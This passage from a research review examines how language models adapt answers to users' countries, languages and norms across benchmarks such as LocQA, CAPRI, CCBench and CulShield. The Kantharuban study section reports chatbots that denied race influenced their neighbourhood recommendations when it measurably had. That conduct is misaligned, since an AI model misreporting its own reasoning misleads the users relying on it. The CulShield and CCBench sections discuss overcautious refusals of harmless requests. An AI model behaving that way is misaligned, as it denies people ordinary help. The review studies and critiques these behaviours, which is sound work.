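The team also tested whether one vector could work for every country, by averaging the vectors for all the countries except the one being tested. With two answer options, this raised the local share from 58% to 67%, but the averaged vector might only have pushed Gemma away from American answers. With five options, avoiding the American answer still leaves four others, and the averaged vector raised the local share from 31% to 46%. A country's own vector raised it to 52%, and stating the country raised it to 87%.

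In the stories, steering scored higher on faithfulness on average than stating the country did (0.30 compared with 0.21), although Bengali accounted for most of the difference. Steering scored slightly lower on stereotyping (0.14 compared with 0.17), but in French it scored higher. Most of these differences are within the margins of error, and GPT-4o was the only judge.

In three sample responses, steering produced answers from the right region but the wrong country, an error that the scores could easily miss. The model was asked in English for a traditional dance. When steered toward Turkey, it described the dabke, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. When steered toward Bangladesh, it described bharatanatyam, from Tamil Nadu in southern India. With the vector for Russia, it gave a recipe for Ukrainian borscht.

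A more selective method may work better. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognizable concepts, such as tea or olive oil. They built their steering vectors from the features that best distinguish 22 countries.

Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models responded to the same kind of writing prompts, and two LLM judges compared the responses. For Gemma 2 9B, the judges rated steering as more culturally faithful than stating the country in 48% of comparisons and less faithful in 24%. They rated the cultural details from steering as rarer in 53% of comparisons and less rare in 17%. Steering adds no new training, so the model must already have had these details available. But rewarding rarity without local readers is risky, because an obscure detail from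 the wrong country might also look rare to a judge.

Khanuja and colleagues used the same features to classify responses to prompts that named no country. About 33% were closest to the profile for the United States and 27% to that for the United Kingdom. However, they did not vary the language of the prompts, and an Anglophone default is easier to defend when the user writes in English.

### American answers in other languages

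Veselovsky and colleagues gave models options to choose from, whereas Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) let them answer freely in *Location Not Found*. Their benchmark, LocQA, has 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, the drinking age and the shape of a stop sign. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and recorded the correct answers for 49 locales (combinations of a language and a country). The translations avoid local terms that would give away the country, so the Hebrew version uses "parliament" instead of "Knesset".

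Mor-Lan and colleagues distinguish a model's capability from its propensity. Capability is whether the model can give the answer for Indonesia when asked about Indonesia, and propensity is which country's answer it gives when a question in Indonesian names no country. Most cultural benchmarks name the country, so they test only capability. LocQA mainly tests propensity.

To measure the tendency to give American answers, they compare how often a model gives them with how often they would be correct by coincidence:

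$$B_{US} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \mathbb{I}(A_{US} \in M(q)) - \frac{1}{|Q||C|}\sum_{q}\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{I}(A_{US} = A(q,c))$$

$Q$ is the set of questions and $C$ is the set of countries for the language. $M(q)$ is the model's response, $A_{US}$ is the American answer and $A(q,c)$ is the correct answer in country $c$. $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

LocQA's French question about the emergency number, for example, covers Belgium, Canada, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, France, Haiti, Mali and Switzerland. If only Canada shared the American number, 911, the expected value would be 1/7, or 0.14. A response that included 911 would then contribute 1 − 0.14 = 0.86 to the score, and one that gave only 112 would contribute −0.14. If every country shared the American answer, the expected value would be 1, and giving that answer would contribute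 nothing.

The 32 models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, which are about a year behind the current flagships. On average, 50% of their responses in the 11 languages other than English included the American answer, compared with an expected 26%. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the responses containing American answers into five types.

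| Type | Share of all responses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 17.5% | Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, a model lists the codes for Korea, the US and Canada, and Japan |
| Selection | 8.7% | Asked in Spanish for the emergency number, a model gives 911, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain |
| Erasure | 6.5% | Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, a model gives the date of the American one |
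| Framing | 1.4% | Asked in Spanish how many forms verbs have, a model compares Spanish with English |
| Valid overlap | About 16% (the remainder) | Asked in Indonesian for the drinking age, a model says 21, which is correct in Indonesia |

Only erasure resembles the orange pumpkin, and it makes up about one in 15 responses. The Korean response is arguably good, since the model has no access to the user's location and the Korean code comes first. The Spanish response is correct for tens of millions of people.

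The formula also gives higher bias scores to responses that contain several answers. The expected value assumes one answer per question, but the observed value counts a response as American if the American answer appears anywhere in it. A model that listed the correct emergency number for all seven French-speaking countries would mention 911 for Canada and get the maximum bias score. The difference between 50% and 26% therefore partly reflects how often models hedge by giving more than one answer.

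Models that gave fewer concrete answers tended to have lower bias scores (the correlation between bias and the rate of answering was 0.80). The LLM judge found neither an American nor a local answer in 18% of responses, with rates ranging from 5% to 51% across models. When Mor-Lan and colleagues counted only responses with a concrete answer, the ranking of models was similar but not identical, with a correlation of 0.81.

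The bias also depended on the topic. It was 30 points for questions about the state and the country, such as the currency and the emergency number, but only 5 for questions about law. Several of the legal questions, such as whether carrying pepper spray is illegal, have yes-or-no answers, so the American answer is often right by coincidence.

When a language was spoken in several countries, the models gave the answers of some countries much more often than those of others. In Spanish, they favoured the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina over Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. The number of speakers in a country explained about 41% of the variation in how well the models represented it. If a model has to pick one answer to a Spanish question, the Mexican answer will be right for more people than the Honduran one, but that doesn't help a Honduran user much. More cultural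 knowledge would not let a model work out the country from the Spanish language alone.

### The effect of further training

Mor-Lan and colleagues compared several open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave both versions three neutral examples, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so that the untuned models would give short answers. Instruction tuning increased the American bias in every model family, but it also made the models represent countries that share a language more evenly.

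Both effects seem to come from longer answers. Tuned models listed more answers per question, and this increase correlated with the increase in American bias (0.95). Mor-Lan and colleagues conclude that tuning makes answers more inclusive, and that the additional example is repeatedly the United States. They may be right, but giving more answers also makes it more likely that the American one is among them. Better evidence would be a count of how often the models added the United States compared with other foreign countries.

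Training that brings a model's languages closer together may cause a different problem. In *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) tested four methods that help a model use in one language what it has learned in another. They applied the methods to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One test used academic questions with the same answer everywhere, and the other used questions about everyday life with the country removed, so that only the language pointed to it.

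All four methods raised the average score on the academic questions, by between 0.3 and 2.3 points, and lowered it on the local ones. One method gained 1.9 points on the academic questions and lost 3.4 on the local ones. Han and colleagues call the loss "cultural erasure", but a model could score lower on questions that don't name a country either because it lost the facts or because it stopped treating the language as a clue.

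They also found that steering works best in the middle layers for the shared facts and in deeper layers for the local ones. Applying a separate vector at each depth improved both scores, but the methods still reduced the model's ability to give local answers.

### When the question names the locale

Mor-Lan and colleagues also asked the LocQA questions with a label such as "Locale: Mexico", to see whether models still gave American answers when they did not have to infer the country. More accurate models gave the American answer in a larger share of their errors, with a correlation of 0.49 across all the models and 0.64 among those with accuracy above 70%. The researchers conclude that American bias is not just a fallback for missing knowledge and that building larger models will not remove it.

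American answers can make up a larger share of a model's errors even as they become less common. Suppose one model is 70% accurate and 20% of its errors are American answers, while another is 90% accurate and 40% of its errors are American answers. The first model gives six wrong American answers per 100 questions, and the second gives four.

The questions in the two versions of LocQA are matched, so comparing a model's answers pair by pair would show how much of the 6.5% erasure comes from missing knowledge and how much from facts the model had but did not use. The correlations across models cannot separate these two causes.

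### Weak language or missing knowledge

Even when a question names the country, a model can fail because it knows the language poorly. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this problem from a lack of access to local knowledge. They tested 79 models in 13 languages, each paired with one locale, on two kinds of multiple-choice questions. General questions, such as those about science, require no local knowledge. Local questions come mostly from regional exams, and native speakers confirmed that they depend on local culture. The models answered both kinds in English and in the local language.

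Comparing raw accuracy would be misleading, because one set of questions might be harder than the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a difficulty $b$ for each question and an ability $\theta$ for each model, with a separate ability for each kind of question in each language. The probability of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If its ability is one point higher, the chance is 73%. These abilities are invented to illustrate the comparison.

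| | Local language | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 (GlobalGap) |
| Local questions | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 (LocalGap) |

The GlobalGap estimates how much weaker the model is in the local language when culture is irrelevant. The LocalGap combines this weakness with any advantage of asking about a culture in its own language. Subtracting the first from the second leaves the advantage, which Zhang and colleagues call the KnowledgeGap:

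$$\text{KnowledgeGap} = -0.3 - (-1.0) = 0.7$$

This model scores a full point lower in the local language than in English on general questions, but only 0.3 points lower on local ones. Something about the local language therefore makes up for most of the handicap on local questions. The local-question scores alone don't show this benefit, because they are still higher in English.

The real results follow this pattern. The GlobalGap was never positive and averaged −0.79, so a model with a 50% chance in the local language would have about a 69% chance in English. The LocalGap was mixed, and the KnowledgeGap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and locale. The averages below are grouped by how much digital text and data the languages have, from least to most.

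| Languages | GlobalGap | LocalGap | KnowledgeGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | 0.22 | 0.77 |

The handicap shrinks as the amount of data grows, while the KnowledgeGap shows no clear trend. The KnowledgeGap was larger for models from the region concerned. Chinese models, for example, averaged 1.44 on Chinese, compared with 0.74 for other models. The four proprietary models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) had the smallest handicaps, and for most locales they answered local questions better in the local language than in English.

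Five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic also did better on local questions in their own language than in English. Their KnowledgeGap was larger than that of general models only for Greek and Polish. For Persian and Arabic it was slightly smaller, so the adaptation seems to have improved the models' command of the language more than their access to local facts.

The subtraction is valid only if the language handicap is the same for both kinds of question, and the direction of translation makes this doubtful. The general questions were translated from an English test into the local language, while Claude Sonnet 4 translated the local questions from the local language into English. If translation makes a question even slightly harder, it lowers the local-language score on general questions and the English score on local ones. Both effects increase the KnowledgeGap. Models may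 also have seen some of the questions during training, most likely in the original language, which would increase the gap too.

Native speakers checked the English translations, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those rated good, so clumsy wording probably does not explain an average advantage of 0.7 or more. But even a good translation can replace a familiar local term with an English phrase that rarely appears in texts about the subject. The local language then gives better access to the knowledge simply because the question uses the same words as the texts the model learned from.

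The prompts for local questions also began with the name of the country, so these results do not show whether a model would infer the country from the language. But they help interpret the gap that Veselovsky and colleagues measured between English questions that state the country and local-language questions that do not. The switch to English probably makes that gap look too small for French, where models did better on local questions in French than in English, and too large for Bengali.

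## Conversations that reveal the user's country or norms indirectly

Someone writing to a chatbot in English may still reveal their country by mentioning a French shop or giving a Brazilian postcode. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested whether models infer the user's country from such cues and adapt their answers to it. The models usually identified the country from one or two cues, but often answered in another country's units of measurement. Telling them to identify the country first solved most of the problem for the larger models.

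### Choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit

The team's dataset, CAPRI, consists of short English conversations between a user and a chatbot about a picture. In most of them, the user ends by asking for a temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. One picture shows a thermometer with Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If it reads 40 °C, the right answer is "40 °C" for a French user and "104 °F" for an American. The scoring checks only the unit, so a model that misreads the scale can still get credit.

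The users come from Brazil, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each conversation with two gaps and then filled the gaps with details from each country. In one conversation, about a thermometer, the user contacts customer support and gives a name and a phone number. Each conversation has six versions.

| Cue level | What comes before the question, for a French user |
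|---|---|
| Null | Nothing |
| Neutral | The whole conversation, with vague wording in place of the cues |
| One cue | The conversation up to the name, Antoine |
| Two cues | The conversation up to the phone number, 06 12 34 56 78 |
| Full implicit | The whole conversation, with both cues |
| Explicit | The neutral conversation, plus "I am from France" |

The models did two tasks with every version. In the background task, they read the conversation and named the user's country. In the unit task, they also saw the picture and answered the question. The unit task's prompt included an instruction to suit the answer to the user's preferences and cultural background, but no instruction to infer that background.

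A single cue may leave some doubt, since not everyone called Antoine is French. Miao and colleagues describe what a model should ideally do with a formula that averages the answer over the possible backgrounds:

$$P(y \mid X) = \sum_{B} P(y \mid X, B)\,P(B \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is the conversation, $B$ is a possible background and $y$ is an answer. $P(B \mid X)$ is the probability the model assigns to that background, and $P(y \mid X, B)$ is the probability that it would give that answer to a user with that background. The numbers below are invented.

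| Possible country | Probability of the country | Probability of Celsius for that country | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.760 |
| Brazil | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| United States | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | | **0.860** |

A model that linked its guess about the user's country to its knowledge of units would use Celsius 86% of the time. A model that used Celsius 60% of the time regardless of its guess would do so however sure it was that the user was French. The first model's rate is higher than its 80% confidence in France because it would still use Celsius if it mistook a French user for a Brazilian. The same mistake would give the wrong currency for prices, so with the same beliefs and reliability, the model would answer in euros only 76% of the time (0.80 × 0.95).

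### The country is easier than the unit

The team tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models of up to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2 families. All except the Llama models are recent, but every model tested is much smaller or cheaper than the current flagships.

Without cues, the models almost never named the right country. With one cue, the best model in each family was right about 80% of the time, and with two cues it was almost always right. Accuracy on units started between 30% and 60% and rose far more slowly. When the user stated the country, the gap narrowed for every model except Llama.

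The study reports averages for the two tasks. Averages usually leave the size of a knowledge-application gap uncertain, but they are enough here because a model that identifies nearly every user's country must also have identified it in nearly all the conversations where it chose the wrong unit. The team did not separately ask the models which units each country uses. The explicit version only partly substitutes for that question, so it remains unclear whether Llama lacked this knowledge or failed to use it.

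Nine of the ten countries use Celsius, and most also use metric units for the other measurements. Based on the number of conversations of each kind, a model that ignored the user and always answered in metric units and dollars would get about 74% of all the answers right, which makes the low scores more striking. Price is the best test of adaptation because every country in the set has its own currency, so answering in dollars is right only for Americans.

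When asked to name a user's country with no conversation to go on, the models most often said it was unknown, but when they did guess, they most often guessed the United States. Qwen3-VL 32B named it 94% of the time. Gemini, however, mostly defaulted to metric units, contrary to American practice, though it gave every price in dollars. Miao and colleagues say the other models were similar. That seems inconsistent with a starting score of 30%, so at least one model must have used imperial units fairly often or failed to give a recognisable unit.

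Word counts from large collections of web text explain only some of these habits. "USD" appears about twice as often as the other currencies in the study combined, which fits the preference for dollars. But imperial units are more common than metric ones for speed, and the two are about equally common for area.

A small follow-up suggests that the tendency to answer in dollars persists even when the language reveals the country. Qwen3-VL 32B was given the conversations about prices translated into Korean, French and Portuguese. It now identified the country almost every time, even from the question alone. But it still answered in dollars 29% of the time when given only the question, and 5% of the time when given the whole conversation with both cues.

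### How people did

People also played the chatbot, and 91.2% of their answers used the right unit, with more than 85% correct for each kind of measurement. All of them had lived for at least five years in the country whose users they were answering, and a warm-up quiz about its celebrities reminded them of that country. They could therefore have done well by using its units every time, without noticing any cues.

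To catch this, the team included some conversations with American users as controls. Annotators for the other nine countries chose American units in 75.0% of them, which is a better measure of how well people adapt. The results ranged from 18 out of 19 for the Iranian annotators to 1 out of 10 for the Israeli ones. The team also excluded annotators who got most of their answers wrong, so even 75% may be too high. A perfect score is therefore a demanding standard for a model, although the annotators' choices did show that the cues were generally clear enough to use.

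### Telling the model to think about the user first

In the main test, the models had to answer immediately. Their unit scores improved when Miao and colleagues let them reason first, and improved much more when a prompt told them to infer the user's background before answering. The best models then did at least as well on units as on countries, which is possible because many countries share the same units.

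With this prompt, larger models were much more likely to explicitly use the inferred country to choose the unit. Qwen3-VL 32B did this in 97% of its reasoning, compared with 71% for the 8-billion-parameter version. In the Gemma family, the figure fell from 93% for the largest model to 3% for the smallest. The figures for the smaller models are probably too low, because a program identified the connection by searching for linking words such as "so" and "since". In a sample of ten passages from Qwen3-VL 32B that failed this search, nine connected the country to the unit in some other way.

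Missing knowledge therefore does not explain the larger models' original errors well. The prompt advised the model to think about the user's country and its units, but supplied neither. A developer can add that advice to any prompt, but has to know in advance that the user's background will matter. Current flagship models usually reason before they answer, so they may need less help, though reasoning without the advice did not close the gap in this study.

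More variation between countries does not always mean better adaptation. CAPRI also includes questions with no fixed answer, such as whether a clock shows "evening" or "night", and the models' answers to these differed more between countries as cues accumulated. In one set of clock pictures, though, a single cue changed Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the model was reacting to the presence of a cue, whatever country it pointed to.

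### Health advice for people who follow only some norms

Knowing a user's country is enough to choose a currency but not to predict their norms, because many people ignore some of their culture's norms. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola et al., 2026) tests whether models can tell which norms a particular person follows. It describes 60 fictional people, ten each from Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese cultures, and has models answer 52 real health questions for each one.

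The norms come from health profiles written by cultural experts, and each depends on one or more values. For example, an Afghan patient may hesitate to ask questions out of respect for authority and a wish to be polite. The team randomly decided whether each fictional person held each value, scored as 1 or −1, and averaged the scores of the values behind a norm:

$$\mu_k(N) = \frac{1}{|V_N|}\sum_{v \in V_N} A_k(v)$$

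$V_N$ is the set of values behind norm $N$, and $A_k(v)$ is person $k$'s score for value $v$. In the example, someone who holds both values has an average score of 1 and follows the norm, while someone who holds neither has an average of −1 and avoids it. Someone who holds only one has an average of 0, and the test omits the norm for that person.

Before each health question, the model could read 18 earlier conversations between the person asking and a chatbot. These never stated the person's culture. They mentioned practices directly, such as eating halal food or leaving decisions to elders, and showed communication norms through the person's style, such as reluctance to discuss reproductive health. GPT-5.2 wrote a checklist of how a response should accommodate each norm the person followed or avoided, then marked the responses against it.

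The follow rate is the share of norms the person followed that a response accommodated, and the avoid rate is the equivalent share for norms the person avoided. The table leaves out Qwen 3.5, which often gave no final answer when the prompt contained extra context.

| Model | Rate | Question only | With history | Step by step | Norms stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Follow | 3.5% | 6.5% | 10.3% | 22.2% |
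| | Avoid | 47.3% | 51.7% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Follow | 2.1% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 26.7% |
| | Avoid | 38.2% | 45.3% | 46.9% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Follow | 2.3% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 23.7% |
| | Avoid | 38.2% | 46.0% | 46.4% | 27.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Follow | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 14.5% |
| | Avoid | 39.7% | 37.9% | 39.0% | 25.5% |

Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that models are good at suppressing taboos and other norms that a person avoids, but rarely follow positive cues. They attribute this to a Western default. Ordinary medical advice, for example, is written for patients who make their own decisions, so it suits a Nepali user who doesn't want family involved but not one who does. A model could give both users this advice without noticing anything about either of them.

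The first column of figures strongly supports this explanation. GPT-5.2's avoid rate was 47.3% before it saw any history and only 4.4 points higher afterward. A high avoid rate is therefore weak evidence that a model resists stereotypes, since generic or overcautious responses can also produce one.

The changes between columns are better evidence of adaptation than the rates themselves. For three of the four models, the history raised the avoid rate by more points than the follow rate, so some asymmetry remains after allowing for the default. But when the prompt stated the person's norms, the follow rate rose 13 to 25 points above its level for the question alone. The avoid rate barely changed for GPT-5.2 and Gemini, and it fell by 10 points or more for DeepSeek and Llama. When given a list of norms, models seem better at adding something for a norm the person follows than at leaving out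 one the person rejects. Mentioning a rejected norm may prompt some models to bring it up.

Step-by-step prompting helped much less than in CAPRI. It raised Gemini's follow rate from 4.9% to 10.5%, but stating the norms raised it to 26.7%, so the models still missed much of what the history revealed when prompted to work step by step. Even with the norms stated, they failed to accommodate about three quarters of the norms the user followed. These models had to fit several norms into advice that also had to be medically sound, whereas choosing a unit affects one word of the answer.

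The checklist was probably too demanding. A Chinese persona followed or avoided almost 16 norms on average. The full list of Chinese norms includes avoiding appointments on the 4th, 14th and 24th, and reluctance to donate organs. GPT-5.2 selected questions that it rated as relevant to more than 90% of the norms, but a good answer about a skin problem would rarely need to mention organ donation. Without scores for doctors or people from these cultures, it is unclear what follow rate would be good.

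The marking is also unreliable. On 50 responses, GPT-5.2 agreed 64% and 62% of the time with two human annotators, who agreed with each other 74% of the time. GPT-5.2 also wrote the chatbot's side of the earlier conversations and was one of the models under test. Differences of a few points, including many of those between the first three columns, are weak evidence. The follow rate rises much more when the prompt states the norms, and this happens in all four models.

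### Noticing a problem during a conversation

A model can also miss a cultural problem even when it knows everyone's nationality. SocialCC, by Wu and colleagues, contains 3,060 scenarios covering 60 countries. In one, a model plays Sasha, who is arranging work with a colleague. The colleague, Jim, played by another model, proposes that the team, including Mary from the Netherlands, work on 27 April, which is King's Day, a Dutch national holiday. The test first checks whether Sasha objects unprompted. Jim then hints at the problem, which shows whether Sasha knows about the holiday, and finally proposes something that conflicts with Dutch values about leisure.

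GPT-4o identified the initial problem in 45% of scenarios and showed the relevant everyday knowledge in 61%, which fits the idea that models have knowledge they don't use. GPT-4.1 showed the opposite pattern, identifying 69% of the problems but showing the knowledge in only 58%, and Llama 3.1 70B was similar to GPT-4.1. A model can identify a problem without having the exact fact. For example, one model avoided giving chrysanthemums to a Dutch patient because people in China associate them with death, although it seemed to lack the knowledge that they have a similar meaning in the Netherlands.

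These models are now old, and a high score for noticing can reflect general wariness as well as knowledge. But GPT-4.1 also behaved better, reaching its goal without causing a cultural conflict in 58% of scenarios, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. In most of the remaining scenarios, both models reached the goal but ignored the other person's culture.

### When adaptation is unwelcome

CAPRI uses units because they are relatively safe to adapt. Each country's units are standardised, so there is a right answer, and getting kilometres instead of miles is unlikely to offend anyone. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that adapting to culture more broadly can reinforce stereotypes, misjudge what users want and ignore people who belong to more than one culture.

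In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent seven chatbots about 120,000 artificial requests for recommendations of American universities or neighbourhoods. In some, the user stated their race and asked the chatbot to keep it in mind. In others, the user only mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as an organisation they volunteered for, or wrote in a particular dialect. Stating a race had the largest effect on the recommendations, but mentioning an associated organisation or interest also shifted them toward places where more people of that race lived or studied. Dialect had little effect.

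The chatbots often denied that race had played any part. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet denied this to Black users, the neighbourhoods it had recommended were 17.1% Black on average, compared with 12.5% when users gave no sign of their race. The difference is modest but could matter to someone choosing where to live. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that chatbots should adapt only when the user wants it and should be open about doing so. They also found that when users gave no sign of their identity, the recommendations resembled those for white users, so advice that doesn't adapt isn't neutral and can also be unfair.

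A model may also rely on a stereotype that contradicts what the user has said. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used linear probes to examine how three small open models represented the user during a conversation. In one example, a man states his gender and then talks about clothing design, and Gemma 2 9B starts treating him as a woman. Steering the model's activations toward the user's stated identity largely corrected such errors.

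A model's answers can match individuals better on average and still be too typical of their demographic groups. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the age, education, occupation and other details of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, then had the models answer 55 of the survey's questions. With these profiles, the average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and each person's own rose slightly, from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the centre of their demographic group than their own answers were. The answers of another person from the same group were closer to the centre about 50% of the time.

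Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but their comparison is too strict. Someone who knows only a stranger's age and occupation can do no better than guess near the group's average, so even a perfect guesser with only that information would score close to 100%. Replacing the profile with a conversation lowered GPT-5.1's score to 32.4%, but its answers then matched individuals less well than when it knew nothing about them. The study is better evidence that demographic details reveal little about an individual than that models use them badly.

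*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a study in which people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between responses reflecting different values. In every country, a substantial share of people fell into each of the study's four combinations of values. A user's country is therefore a weak guide to which response they will prefer.

Some users want adaptation. *Culture is Everywhere* (2025) mentions Korean users who look for workarounds to keep a chatbot's language formal. On medical questions, a survey across three Western health systems in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) found no consensus on whether answers should stay consistent or adapt, and opinions differed significantly between the United States and Germany. Models also seem bad at identifying when to adapt. According to *Re-Centering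 Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), they treat too many of a user's characteristics as relevant and often fail to produce personalised responses that people prefer.

Whether a failure to adapt counts as an error should therefore depend on what the user has asked for or revealed. CAPRI's prompt asks for a customised answer, so it is fair to count the wrong currency as a mistake. But the required format allows only one unit, even though a chatbot unsure of the user's country could sensibly give both, as in "40 °C (104 °F)". CAPRI also includes no users who depart from their country's convention, such as an American chemist who prefers Celsius.

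CCBench includes people who reject their culture's norms, so a model cannot get a good overall score by applying every norm to everyone. Its error counts are easier to justify when the person has mentioned a practice, such as eating halal food, than when the model must guess a preference from a polite or hesitant style. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) let community members help decide where culture matters. More than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore answered only questions they had rated as realistic, culturally important and likely to get different answers elsewhere. The communities chose different situations, so a single checklist of topics would not suit all of them.

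## Taboos that models recognise and then overlook

Someone who asks a model for help buying a green hat for a Chinese friend has not asked about Chinese customs, but would surely want to know that in China a green hat implies that a man's partner has cheated on him. The request gives the friend's nationality, so the model only has to recall the taboo when it is relevant, without inferring the culture or guessing how closely the user follows it.

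*The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* introduces CulShield, a benchmark of 2,021 taboos from 77 countries and territories. By the team's count, GPT-4o mini recognised about 95% of the taboos in English but responded safely to only 28% of requests involving them. Several features of the test exaggerate this gap, though some of it would probably remain without them. More surprisingly, recognising a taboo made hardly any difference to whether the model responded safely.

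### One taboo, three questions

CulShield has three kinds of question, each with its own score.

| Test | Green-hat version | Right response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Can one give a Chinese man a green hat? | No | Accuracy: the share of correct answers |
| Excessive caution | Can one give a Saudi man a green hat? | Yes | Over-sensitivity rate: the share of wrong answers |
| Trap | Help me choose a stylish green hat for a Chinese friend. | Point out the problem | Safety violation rate: the share of responses judged unsafe |

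Green hats have positive associations in Saudi Arabia, so the second question identifies models that react to the hat without considering the country. It also detects models that always answer "no". Such a model could get a high accuracy on the knowledge questions if the right answer is usually "no", as in the published examples, but its over-sensitivity rate would be 100%. The trap in the table is adapted from the training data, which the team built in the same way as the test.

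The team tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, all well behind current flagships. In English, accuracy ranged from 45% to 77%, over-sensitivity from 11% to 42% and violations from 67% to 92%. Letting the models reason first lowered the violation rate only slightly, from 76% to 69% for Qwen3-8B and from 73% to 67% for Qwen3-14B.

### Recognised and unrecognised taboos

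The team sorted the taboos into the four outcomes described in the first section. These are GPT-4o mini's results in English.

| | Safe response | Unsafe response |
|---|---|---|
| **Recognised** | 27.2% | 68.2% |
| **Not recognised** | 1.2% | 3.3% |

The team's evidence for a knowledge-application gap is that GPT-4o mini recognised but responded unsafely to 68.2% of the taboos. The paper does not compare the rates of safe responses to recognised and unrecognised taboos, but the rates can be calculated from its figures. GPT-4o mini responded safely to 29% of the taboos it recognised (27.2 / (27.2 + 68.2)) and 27% of those it did not (1.2 / (1.2 + 3.3)). Results were similar for the other models with published English figures, except that Qwen3-8B did better on taboos it did not recognise.

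| Model | Recognised | Safe when recognised | Safe when not recognised | Unrecognised taboos (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 29% | 27% | 90 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95% | 31% | 27% | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 31% | 38% | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 21% | 19% | 400 |

Most of the groups of unrecognised taboos are small. GPT-4o mini's 27% is based on about 90 taboos, so it has a margin of error of roughly nine points either way, and Qwen3-8B's reversed order could easily be due to chance. Llama's figures are the most informative because it failed to recognise so many taboos. They are consistent with recognition helping by a few points, but probably not by more than about seven.

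If recognising a taboo hardly affects whether a model responds safely, most of the safe responses may come from general caution. A model might decline a request because it would sound rude in any country, without using any fact about the country in question. The 27.2% in the top left cell would then include some responses that don't draw on cultural knowledge.

The results by country also fit this explanation. On the knowledge questions, models tended to do better on English-speaking countries than on South Asian ones. But when the trap questions were in English, GPT-4o mini committed more violations for countries culturally closer to the English-speaking world (the correlation between violations and cultural distance was −0.47). A foreign setting alone may make a model more cautious. Another possible reason is that taboos in closer countries are milder, so models are less likely to mention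 them.

*AdaCultureSafe* found a similar lack of connection between knowledge and respect with different questions. For each of about 4,800 descriptions of customs, it used five multiple-choice questions to test knowledge and five provocative requests to test how respectfully models responded. The rank correlations between the two scores were −0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 for three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.8 out of 100 for respect on the customs where it scored highest for knowledge and 56.4 on those where it scored lowest.

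These correlations were unlikely to be high because the models had similar scores on the knowledge questions, from 81% to 89% correct. Handling the requests well also depends more on tact than on knowledge. One request was to criticise Vietnamese ancestor worship, which a model can decline to do without any knowledge of the custom.

### How a model could recognise 95% of taboos

GPT-4o mini recognised 95% of the taboos but answered only 76% of the knowledge questions correctly. There are about 3.4 knowledge questions per taboo, and the paper does not state how the team combined the answers into one verdict. The team most likely counted a taboo as recognised if the model answered at least one question about it correctly. Requiring every answer to be correct would make 95% practically impossible, and requiring most to be correct would probably give a lower figure.

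That would be a very easy test, because someone flipping a coin to answer three yes-or-no questions would get at least one right seven times out of eight. The model could therefore have been unaware of many "recognised" taboos, which would also help explain why the two groups got such similar responses.

The two unsafe cells add up to 71.5%, almost exactly GPT-4o mini's violation rate on the individual trap questions, so the count of unsafe responses was not lenient in the same way. Counting knowledge leniently and behaviour normally will make the gap between them look too large.

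If GPT-4o mini knew 76% of the taboos and responded safely to 28.5%, then it knew at least 48% of the taboos but did not respond safely to them. Correcting the 76% for random guessing reduces it to 52%, which still leaves a gap of at least 24%. Both estimates of the gap assume the violation rate is accurate, which is hard to justify.

### What the traps count as a violation

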